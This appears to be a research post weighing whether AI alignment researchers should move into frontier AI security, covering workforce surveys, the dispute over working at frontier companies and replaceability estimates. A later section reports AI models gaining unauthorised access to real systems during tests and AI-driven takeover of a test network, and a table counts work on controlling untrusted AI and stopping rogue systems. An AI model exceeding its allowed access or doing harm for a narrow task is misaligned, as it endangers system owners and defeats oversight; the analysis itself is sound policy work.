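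Three-quarters expected to stay with their employer for the next year, but that isn't strong evidence of loyalty. In *Tech workers are 'job hugging', ISACA warns, as AI reshapes their roles*, Shepherd (2026) quotes a manager at a German security company who thinks people are staying in unsatisfying jobs because new ones are hard to find.

Security staff particularly want leaders who take security seriously. Marks (2026), in *The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII*, asked 380 members of a professional association what most determines their job satisfaction. Leaders' commitment to strong security came first, at 39 per cent, followed by pay and career development support, at 35 per cent each. Working with highly skilled colleagues was chosen by 27 per cent. Security Today (2026) reports that 73 per cent of security staff were satisfied with their careers if they thought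 their organisation made security a core priority, compared with 19 per cent of those who felt it didn't back their department. Some of that gap may exist because people who are unhappy for other reasons judge their employers more harshly.

Ordinary career concerns also matter a lot. IANS Research's *The 2026 Cybersecurity Talent Crisis Is Already Here* (2026) reports that job satisfaction has a correlation of 0.63 with career progression, 0.53 with satisfaction with pay and 0.50 with work-life balance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. In the survey Shepherd describes, which covered more than 1,000 technology workers in and outside security, 29 per cent of those who had left a job did so for better prospects, 28 per cent for higher pay and 23 per cent for more interesting work.

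A frontier AI company can offer most of these things. It pays well, its security problems are hard, and it has obvious reasons to care about them. So it can recruit many security professionals without convincing them that AI might end the world.

These surveys provide little evidence about loyalty to a country. The best evidence, which is indirect, is that some specialists stay in government even though companies would pay them far more. But they may stay for the work, since a government hacker who enjoys breaking into foreign networks can't legally do it anywhere else.

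There is also little evidence on whether security professionals worry about catastrophic risk from AI. 80,000 Hours believes that far fewer focus on worst-case scenarios than on modest harms from current models. A former acting technical director at Australia's cyber intelligence agency gives two reasons. Vendors have sold security staff one supposedly revolutionary AI product after another for more than a decade, so many now distrust any large claim about AI. Their employers also pay them to worry about compliance, ransomware and reputational damage, which leaves little time for anything more speculative. In the former director's experience, security staff don't reject the case for catastrophic risk, and many become alarmed after taking a course on how AI models fail.

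That is one person's testimony, in a post that an online forum rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The practitioner also runs such a course, and the people who take it have already chosen to learn about AI security. The surveys only partly support the claim about weariness. When Marks asked how organisations should deal with the shortage of security skills, only 24 per cent chose more investment in AI, one of the least popular answers. But ISC2 found that security staff who use AI tools are mostly positive about them and expect AI to create jobs. Neither finding shows what security staff think about catastrophe, since someone can find today's AI tools useful and still fear later ones.

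### Alignment researchers

Concern about catastrophe is much easier to document among alignment researchers, although the evidence is personal testimony. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. Benton adds that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

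According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and was Benton's manager, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger had worked on these problems for years before there was much money in language models, so he is unlikely to be feigning concern to please an employer.

People who publish their fears are probably more worried than the average researcher, and Benton and Hubinger come from the same team. The field has also changed since Hubinger entered it. Alignment jobs at Anthropic now pay up to $500,000, so they may attract people who just want a well-paid research job. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues for taking such jobs and even assumes that plenty of talented engineers would fill them without caring about the risk of extinction.

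Curiosity about how models work probably keeps many researchers in alignment. An interpretability researcher who loves finding out how a neural network represents an idea has little reason to spend the day reviewing who can log in to a storage server. Concern about catastrophe is therefore more likely than curiosity to move alignment researchers into conventional security, but research on backdoors or hidden model weights might satisfy both motives.

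### Whether concern about AI risk makes someone better at security

One argument that motivation matters is that AI companies have less commercial reason to prevent some thefts than the public would like. A company that leaks its customers' data loses customers. But if a foreign intelligence agency quietly copies a model and uses it to plan cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company may never find out. A security engineer who cares about those people might keep working on the problem after managers have lost interest. 80,000 Hours lists a focus on catastrophic risks among the traits that help in AI security, though it writes for people who want to prevent catastrophes.

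Concern about AI risk might also make someone more willing to delay a product. Suppose that two days before a launch, a security engineer discovers that any researcher's account can read the new model's weights. Fixing this would take a week, and the managers want to launch first. An engineer who thinks a stolen model could kill people might be harder to persuade than one who thinks a theft would only embarrass the company.

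But security professionals have had a lot of practice at this kind of argument. In Marks's survey, 65 per cent agreed that others sometimes see security as a blocker to new technology, and 72 per cent that organisations often make technology decisions without involving the security team. An engineer who has spent ten years telling a bank's managers that their new app isn't ready may be better at winning such arguments than a researcher who feels more strongly about AI.

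Security professionals don't usually need to share their employer's mission. A guard can protect a bank's money without admiring the bank, and an engineer at a drug company can protect a formula without caring about the disease. Much of their reliability comes from professional pride, supervision and the threat of prosecution. Many of the measures in RAND's framework are designed on the assumption that any employee might turn against the company. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is useful because it doesn't depend on either person's beliefs.

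Strong convictions can also bring employees into conflict with their company. On 9 September 2026, *Fortune* reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on security or alignment. Antonin reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

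Coxon's decision shows how conviction can both help and hurt an employer. An employee who will give up valuable shares on principle is hard to pressure into hiding a security flaw, but also hard to keep, because a bigger share grant may not change their mind. If a company had just spent a year training that person in infrastructure security, it would lose the benefit of that training too. Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before explaining the move publicly, and that departure would cause a similar loss. Benton gave the lack of outside scrutiny of AI companies as one reason for joining METR.

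Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to security. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote a memo arguing that the company's defences against foreign spies were far too weak, and later shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that the company had given the memo as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI said the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

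Whichever account is right, an alignment researcher noticed a security problem outside his job and raised it with the company's leadership. Some employers would welcome that, and others would consider it disloyal. The case doesn't show that he would have been good at fixing the problem.

Concern about AI risk is probably a modest advantage in jobs where people choose their own problems, and makes little difference where the task is clear. Someone who issues and cancels cryptographic keys needs to be careful and well trained, but can do the job equally well without being concerned about AI. In security research, concern might affect which threats a person studies. A company could get some of the same benefit by having a concerned researcher help set priorities for a team of ordinary security engineers.

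### The dispute over working at frontier AI companies

The people most worried about AI disagree about whether anyone should work at a frontier AI company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who put safety first to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the companies' claims that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must get there before its rivals.

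Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially insiders' access to information and resources. Along with his warning, he was recruiting for an alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that what it lacks is time and people like them. His interest in recruiting them doesn't make his argument wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied three weeks later in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA is his name for the view that worried people, companies and countries should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness", whatever their rivals do. On that view, concerned employees should quit even if they work on alignment and believe their company is better than its competitors. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development. If the race continues, he wants the more safety-minded companies to build as large a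 lead as they can, then stop just before AI becomes superhuman and use the lead for alignment research. They can do this only if they still employ good alignment researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answers in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a world without a pause. But he doubts that quitting damages those preparations much, and thinks that people clearly do some good by leaving while raising the alarm.

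Halberstadt gives different reasons for taking alignment jobs. If a worried researcher turns down a post, someone equally capable who doesn't care about the risk will take it, so the refusal doesn't slow anything. Insiders can also influence decisions, and resigning attracts more attention than never applying. Halberstadt recommends that, before starting work, people publicly name the company actions that would make them quit.

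Most of this dispute concerns alignment and building models, and security changes the arguments somewhat. Alexander's fallback depends on the leading companies having a lead. A company that is six months ahead loses its lead if a rival steals its weights, so the plan depends on good security at least as much as on good alignment researchers. Security would also help with a global pause. 80,000 Hours argues that countries will struggle to agree on one unless they can secure AI systems and check what others are running. Someone undecided between the two plans could therefore reasonably think that security is useful for both.

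The objection that safety work helps companies to race also applies to security. Halberstadt describes critics who say that companies need alignment before they can release a model, so better alignment techniques speed them up. If a company has promised not to train a more dangerous model until its security reaches a certain level, the engineer who gets it to that level also removes an obstacle to training. Better security speeds the company up if it would otherwise have kept its promise and waited. If it would have trained the model anyway, better security makes the model harder to steal.

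Some people also object to what security protects. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts to the good guys building dangerous AI first because they trust themselves. He also has some sympathy for Chinese and other companies that publish their weights. Someone who shares these views might not want to spend a career keeping the most powerful models in the hands of a few American companies. But a spy agency that steals weights is unlikely to share them, so weak security is a poor way to spread the benefits of AI.

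### Who would still be willing to switch

The dispute keeps some alignment researchers from considering security work. 80,000 Hours thinks frontier companies are especially suitable places to work on protecting AI from outside attackers. A researcher who accepts Bengio's argument would turn down security jobs there, however well they pay.

Concern about AI risk could therefore persuade a researcher to give up interesting work for a security job, but the most concerned researchers may also be the most likely to refuse to join a frontier AI company. The least concerned would join, but they have little reason to leave alignment research.

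If a third of the estimated 600 or so technical AI safety staff would refuse to work for a frontier company, and one in ten of the rest would give up their present research for security, that would leave 40 people. Some of them might lack the right skills or fail the vetting. Both fractions are invented, and the true figure could easily be 10 or 100, but reaching several hundred would require very different assumptions.

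Researchers who refuse to join the companies could still do security work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours mentions government bodies, think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and groups such as the SL5 Task Force. These organisations mostly need people for research, standards and policy, so the dispute reduces the supply of alignment researchers for infrastructure security, detection and response much more than for security research.

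Alignment researchers who already work at a frontier company and have decided to stay are the people most likely to move into its security team. They don't have to decide whether to join, they know the company's systems, and they can usually keep their shares. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Protecting the model weights may appeal to someone who thinks like that. A security manager would still be wise to ask what would make these researchers resign before spending a year training them.

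## Whether frontier AI security is short of people

The value of 40 or so extra recruits depends on whether frontier AI security is short of people and, if so, which people. Employers often say that security is short of staff, but they can mean at least three things.

Sometimes employers have unfilled posts, meaning they have funded and advertised a job but can't find a suitable person at the pay they offer. A company that offers $200,000 to engineers who could earn $300,000 elsewhere could probably solve this problem by paying more.

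A skill can also be scarce, meaning that no salary will produce more people who have it within a year or two. For example, few engineers have built chip firmware that keeps data secret from the rest of the computer. An AI company that doubles its offer may hire one of them from a rival, but the total number won't grow until more engineers have trained.

In other cases employers don't fund the work because they don't want the expense or the delays it would cause. They create no vacancies, so qualified people may even be out of work.

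| Kind of shortage | Evidence that would show it | What would ease it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfilled posts | Adverts open for months, rejected offers, pay rising faster than in similar jobs | Higher pay or lower requirements |
| Scarce skills | Large pay rises with no increase in qualified people, companies hiring from each other | Years of training, or recruits from neighbouring trades |
| Unfunded work | Layoffs, refused requests for staff, known protections that managers put off | Money, regulation, or managers who accept delay |

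One company can have all three problems at once. It might lay off analysts, fail to find a firmware specialist and leave a known weakness unfixed because the fix would delay a product.

### The wider security job market

The largest survey of the profession found shortages of both skills and money. In 2025, 59 per cent of ISC2's 16,029 respondents reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Asked about the causes, 30 per cent said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said they could find the people but couldn't afford them. These answers overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added, but money seems to be at least as big a problem as talent.

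ISC2 sells certifications, so it benefits when people believe that security workers need more skills. That is a reason for caution about the 59 per cent figure, but less of a reason to doubt the budget figure, since it gains little from reporting that employers have no money.

ISC2 has also stopped publishing its best-known number, the global workforce gap. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that ISC2 put the gap at 4.8 million people in 2024, on top of 5.5 million already working. ISC2 asked how many people organisations needed and subtracted the number already employed. This didn't count vacancies, so a manager who wanted ten more analysts but had no money to hire them could add ten to the gap. ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025 because respondents had become more concerned about skills than about headcount. There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition of the study yet, so anyone who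 quotes the 4.8 million is using a two-year-old figure.

In the same survey, 24 per cent of respondents had seen security layoffs at their organisation in the previous year, 36 per cent budget cuts and 39 per cent hiring freezes. Layoffs were most common in cloud services, at 33 per cent, and frontier AI companies want people with cloud experience. But the layoff figures are shares of respondents who saw any layoffs, so dismissing one compliance officer counts the same as dismissing fifty engineers.

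More recent figures from the United States also suggest weak demand. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 security job postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. That comparison overstates the decline because 2025 was unusually strong. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) puts the drop from 2024 at only about 4 per cent. Deidre Diamond, who runs CyberSN, a security staffing firm, thinks turnover among executives explains much of the volatility in hiring security leaders. When a new chief executive arrives, companies put open posts on hold and reconsider budgets, which would leave the work unfunded, at least for a while.

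Only 9.5 per cent of the postings were for entry-level jobs, which leaves little room for newcomers. The share was 7.3 per cent in defence, the category that covers the engineers and analysts who run security controls. The postings don't show how many people employers hired or how long the jobs stayed open.

Some experienced people have also left the US government. CISA, its main civilian cybersecurity agency, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 through buyouts, early retirement and dismissals. Some of those who left had presumably spent years tracking state-backed hackers, which is the kind of experience RAND wants in an SL4 security team. Others helped local governments with basic security and would be no more useful to an AI company than a good engineer from a bank. There seems to be no public count of how many former CISA staff have joined frontier AI companies.

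The cuts could also make the companies' job harder, because Sella Nevo's proposal for screening AI staff depends partly on CISA, which now has fewer people to do it.

### The small pool for frontier work

A weak general market doesn't mean there are spare people who could protect model weights from a foreign intelligence agency. Chaver tried to count the people working on five problems she considers priorities because of the most extreme risks from AI. She listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. The first two rows below are parts of the same problem.

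| Work | Estimated contributors |
| --- | --- |
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft, including work on SL5 | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering, for example by filtering training data | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use models, for example through identity checks and licences | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres are computing | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers safely when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy | 5–15 |
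| Detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, and Chaver's total of about 120 is close to the middle. She estimates that this equals 40 to 60 people working full-time, which would mean the average contributor spends between a third and half of their time on these problems. She doesn't explain how she converted the figure.

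Chaver calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says she probably missed independent and non-public research. The amount of non-public research she missed could be large, because AI companies have good reasons to keep their security work secret. Her definition may also leave out people such as an engineer who maintains OpenAI's login systems but doesn't think of it as work on extreme risks. The SL5 Task Force's technical track alone has about 100 members, so a looser definition of "contributor" could easily double the total.

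A headcount also doesn't show whether a field is small because few of its many applicants were good enough or because nobody created the jobs. Chaver's account of what the field lacks suggests that both are partly true.

She considers mid-career security engineers from frontier AI companies, large cloud providers or national security the scarcest. She also wants people with deep experience of machine learning infrastructure and hardware, people who can write standards or persuade policymakers, and leaders who can start new organisations. The organisations building protections need people who can attack systems as skilfully as a state, to check that those protections work.

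The people on Chaver's list are hard to train quickly. A mid-career engineer needs years of experience, and only a few employers offer the relevant kind. When one frontier company hires such an engineer from another, the industry doesn't gain one. Alignment researchers don't fit the list well, apart from engineers who run training clusters and a few people who could lead organisations or write standards.

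But she also describes much unfunded work. Research groups such as RAND have proposed many protections, but outside the companies there is often no organisation to turn a proposal into something usable. A startup could try, but the gap between what customers want to buy today and SL5 can be large. The work needs founders as well as money, since Coefficient Giving invites funding applications from people who would start such organisations.

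There is less evidence about unfilled posts at the frontier companies. Security was the most common skill in their adverts on 80,000 Hours' job board, but nobody seems to have published how long those posts stay open. Anthropic's Security Labs team has dropped its requirement for seven years' experience. It may have been unable to fill a post, but it might equally have decided that years of experience were a poor guide to ability.

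Pay is also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's high salaries for senior security engineers could mean that their skills are scarce, but it pays alignment researchers about as much, so it may simply pay technical staff well. High pay and a strong reputation can attract experienced people from other companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*, describes how Anthropic has been recruiting Google's data-centre experts, including its head of data-centre design. They aren't security staff, but a company that can recruit them can probably recruit senior cloud security engineers too.

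### Anthropic's training delay

A training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 suggests that its security work was short of time. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

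Six weeks is too short to recruit a senior engineer and get much work out of them, let alone retrain a researcher. Anthropic must therefore have expected most of the benefit to come from its existing staff, who presumably knew at least some of what needed doing but lacked the time to do it. For example, they might have wanted to move weights onto a more isolated system, which is much easier before a large training run starts than halfway through.

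Anthropic also wanted more people working on safety and security. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving over 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens from the same teams in recent months. Rojas gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether few or most of them are going to security.

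Anthropic already employed these people to build more capable models and then decided that it needed them elsewhere, which looks more like a shortage of funding for the work than a shortage of skills. Many of them are probably similar to the cluster engineers who might need six to twelve months to become fully useful in infrastructure security. They could help sooner with tasks that depend on knowing the training system, such as finding every program that reads the weights.

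The transfers are weaker evidence if pretraining staff had less to do during the delay anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about the delay itself, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them.

People also differ on how big a setback the delay was. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland's median estimate is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That figure comes from a forecasting model, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, since customers may wait six weeks longer for a new AI model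 even if the underlying research hardly slows down.

This commercial cost makes companies reluctant to give security staff more time. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that society may need the option to buy time, partly to develop security measures. They added that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for letting capabilities grow more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

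Anthropic's delay therefore suggests a shortage of time more than a shortage of people, though a company with twice as many experienced security engineers might have finished the work before November. The delay was also a single decision by one company, and it concerned alignment as well as security. Most likely, frontier companies need a few more very experienced people and are also reluctant to hold up research to give the people they have time for the work. A large number of new applicants wouldn't solve either problem.

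### How AI changes the demand for security staff

AI is making attacks cheaper, which increases the need for defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break in without help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and nobody had planted a way in. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

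OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network in all 12 of its runs (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median cost was $168, according to a blog post on the test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. But no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could steal weights from a company whose staff were looking for intruders.

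Even so, the test makes RAND's security levels look less stable. An amateur with an unrestricted copy of such a model might now do what only a skilled team could before, so a company may have to improve its security to stay at the same level.

Defenders can use the same models to test their own networks. At $168 a run, a company could test a new cluster every night, whereas before it might have paid an outside team to test it once a year. That should reduce demand for people who do routine penetration testing, but increase demand for people who can deal with what the tests find.

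Software flaws already show this pattern. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November article on the technology site Clubic, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the hard part for a security team is working out which few matter on its own systems and fixing them without breaking anything.

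Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Those figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November article in Infosecurity Magazine. Lack of funding may again be part of the reason for the backlog, since volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software.

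AI agents also create security work through their own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models were supposed to stay inside a test environment, but an outside company had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another at AISI, partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A competent network engineer could have found the open connection, but alignment researchers would be better placed to study why the models used it.

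It's too early to see a clear effect of AI on security hiring. Zorz reports that postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half in a year, much faster than security postings as a whole, as would be expected if AI were taking over routine testing. But in CyberSN's figures, offensive security, the wider category that includes penetration testing, had the same 4.6 per cent share of postings in 2026 as in 2023.

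Even the demand for AI skills is unclear. The AI Workforce Consortium found that cybersecurity job adverts requiring AI skills had doubled and that technical security jobs were becoming more strategic (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*). In CyberSN's data, 14.6 per cent of postings mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, although the share had risen to 20 per cent by September. The two analyses may count different things, since an advert can mention AI without requiring AI skills.

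### Whether AI tools help novices or favour experts

AI tools probably help novices most when it is easy to tell whether a task has succeeded. If a novice asks an AI agent to get a dummy file out of a protected network and the file arrives, the novice knows the network has a flaw. If the file doesn't arrive, the novice can't tell whether the network is secure or the agent missed something. An expert might notice, for example, that the agent never tried the maintenance system.

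The design of a protection is harder to check. An AI tool might write a new rule about who can read a model's weights, and the rule might pass every test but still let in a forgotten contractor account. To catch this, someone has to know that such accounts exist and that attackers look for them.

Alignment researchers could be useful where they can build the automatic checks themselves. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that an automated system met the goal in October. The test covered safeguards against biological weapons, not weight theft, but a small team that can build a similar system for network attacks might contribute more than many individual testers.

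When ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals about AI, 62 per cent did not believe that it had reduced the need for foundational skills, while 26 per cent said it had. Eighty per cent said it was very important to know when to override an AI's decision. People who spent years learning foundational skills have an interest in those skills remaining valuable. Thirty-five per cent of respondents reported spending less time on hands-on tasks, 32 per cent more and 33 per cent about the same.

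AI could ease the shortage of experts by letting each one do more. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 63 per cent of teams using AI security tools reported a significant boost to productivity. But experts who spend their days checking AI output have less time to teach, and a quarter of respondents said they already lacked the time or resources to train staff.

For now, AI is probably making expert judgement scarcer, because tools find flaws faster than people can assess and fix them. This could change within a year or two if models become as good at judging which flaws matter and fixing them as they are at finding them. An alignment researcher who starts a two-year retraining course today runs a considerable risk that AI will do much of the job by the time they finish. A shorter project on when to trust AI security tools would be safer and would use skills the researcher already has, but they would still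 need an experienced security engineer to recognise answers that are plausible but wrong.

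## Whether a switch adds capacity or replaces another hire

An alignment researcher who does two years of good work on a security team may add less than two years of security work overall. If an engineer from a cloud company would otherwise have taken the job, the switch adds only the difference between what the two would have done in it, which is negative if the engineer would have done better.

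Switching may still be useful. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for oversimplifying the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The candidate it picks is probably better than the runner-up, who can do something useful elsewhere.

A formula can allow for most of this. Over a fixed period, such as two years, let:

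- **S** be the security work the researcher does, minus the time colleagues spend supervising them
- **p** be the chance that the employer would have filled the post anyway
- **R** be the security work that the other person would have done
- **L** be the alignment work the researcher would have done by staying
- **q** be the chance that someone fills the researcher's old post
- **B** be the alignment work that this replacement does

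Then:

Additional capacity = S − (p × R)

Alignment work lost = L − (q × B)

Net gain = additional capacity − alignment work lost

In the last line, a year of security work counts the same as a year of alignment work. A reader who thinks one is worth twice as much as the other would need to double the years of the more valuable work before subtracting.

### Two invented examples

All the numbers in these examples are invented. One unit is the work that an experienced person in either field does in a year, and the period is two years.

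Suppose an AI company moves an engineer from its alignment team to an infrastructure security post instead of advertising it. Net of supervision, the engineer does 0.3 units of security work in the first year and 0.8 in the second, so S is 1.1. The company would have had a 90 per cent chance of hiring an experienced outsider, who would have started a few months later and done 1.7 units. Additional capacity is 1.1 − (0.9 × 1.7), or −0.43, so the company loses about five months of an experienced engineer's work.

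The engineer would have done 2 units of alignment work by staying. There is a 90 per cent chance that a less experienced replacement does 1.4 units, so the expected loss to alignment is 2 − (0.9 × 1.4), or 0.74. The switch produces a net loss of 1.17.

Now suppose a similar researcher takes a post at a nonprofit, studying how to detect model weights hidden in a model's answers. They do 1.4 units of security work in two years. Had they not taken the post, there is only a 20 per cent chance that someone else would have, and that person would have done 1.6 units. The additional capacity is 1.4 − (0.2 × 1.6), or 1.08 units. Subtracting the same loss to alignment leaves a net gain of 0.34, about a quarter of the 1.4 units the researcher appears to contribute.

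The answer depends heavily on p, the chance that someone else would have taken the post. In the research example, the net gain disappears once p reaches 41 per cent. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the applicant. Employers may flatter someone they want to hire, so it would also help to ask how long the post has been open and how many other people reached the final interview.

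The negative result in the infrastructure example is less likely if the company advertised the post and chose the researcher over an experienced candidate, because it presumably expected the researcher to do better. If the researcher transferred internally, the company may not have compared them with such a candidate.

### Where the displaced candidate goes

Both examples assume that the person who misses out on the job does nothing else for frontier AI security. But an engineer whom Anthropic doesn't hire might go to OpenAI and take a job from someone else, who takes another job, and so on. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a displacement chain and adds up the effects at each step. The biggest gain may come when someone in the chain takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. But people further along the chain are less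 likely to share the first person's priorities, so that post may have nothing to do with AI.

To include this in the formula, let f be the share of the displaced person's work that becomes extra frontier security work elsewhere. Additional capacity is then S − (p × R × (1 − f)). In the infrastructure example, additional capacity is −0.43 when f is zero, zero when f is 28 per cent, and about a third of a unit when f is 50 per cent. A convert could therefore make their own employer's security slightly worse while improving security across the industry. This is most likely when experienced engineers are scarce, because a rival with a vacancy will be glad to hire the engineer who was turned down.

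Economics gives a rough idea of how often a switch adds capacity rather than replacing another hire. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs appear when one more person enters a labour market. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for different industries. The number of extra jobs is always between zero and one. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to the change in wages, it is a half. If workers respond twice as strongly as employers, it is a third.

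On this analysis, one more person adds less than half a job where skills transfer easily to other industries, and close to a whole job where the work is highly specialised. Where a licensing system or something similar fixes the number of places, the newcomer adds almost nothing. Infrastructure security engineers can also work for banks and cloud providers, so the figure for them is probably below a half. For research on hidden model weights, it may be close to one. A company that has capped its security team is more like the licensing case. These figures are guesses, because 80,000 Hours warns that economists have very little data on how strongly wages affect hiring in particular industries.

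### The case for switching

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser encouraged people who worry about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to consider security careers. Both worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. They argued that states would try to steal advanced AI, that theft would make a careless or malicious developer more likely to deploy it first, and that a member of a good security team could therefore help a lot. They added the same condition as the one in the formula, that the person had to be "better than their replacement" or understand the risks from AI better.

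They had some evidence that replacements were hard to find. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a security expert to help the organisations it funded, and still hadn't hired one. Senior professionals told them it was a seller's market, in which the best people could earn six or seven figures and lead large teams. Security consultants hadn't met their needs either.

But Open Philanthropy was an unusual employer. It wanted one person to work out how states might attack several small organisations, and it couldn't offer the prestige of a big technology company. A reader who had hired security consultants a couple of times found it hard, but no harder than other hiring. A frontier AI company today has more money than Open Philanthropy's grantees did and offers a more recognisable job, so its posts are much more likely to be filled even if a particular candidate doesn't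 apply.

The argument also requires enough people to retrain successfully, and enough jobs for them. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very challenging and didn't know how many people would complete it. At least one reader, a Google employee, applied for and got a six-month rotation as a security engineer because of their post. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there was demand for 3 to 15 such people at the time, and that within ten years there would probably be more than 25 jobs and plausibly more than 75. Chaver's estimate that the equivalent of 40 to 60 people now work full-time on the most extreme risks suggests that the field passed 25 early, although she was counting people at work and they were forecasting demand.

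Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim took up the case in 2022, focusing on how to protect AI companies from states. Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that Anthropic's security team at the time consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Almost anyone competent who joined would have added capacity. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen, under a leader with long experience at Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon. The argument for joining as an ordinary security engineer is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022.

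Ladish also considered security one of the more tractable problems in AI safety, because people already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware. The main task is to bring in good people and apply what they know. That is a reason to put more people on the problem, but it favours those who already know the techniques.

Chaver has a more specific reason to think some switches would add capacity. She believes people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to work on protecting computer systems from rogue AI. This work includes finding ways to use AI workers that nobody can fully trust, and detecting and shutting down AI systems that run without permission. She counts one to five contributors working on these unauthorised systems, compared with 150 to 200 on securing critical infrastructure. If she is right, p is low for these problems, and most of a competent newcomer's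 work would be additional.

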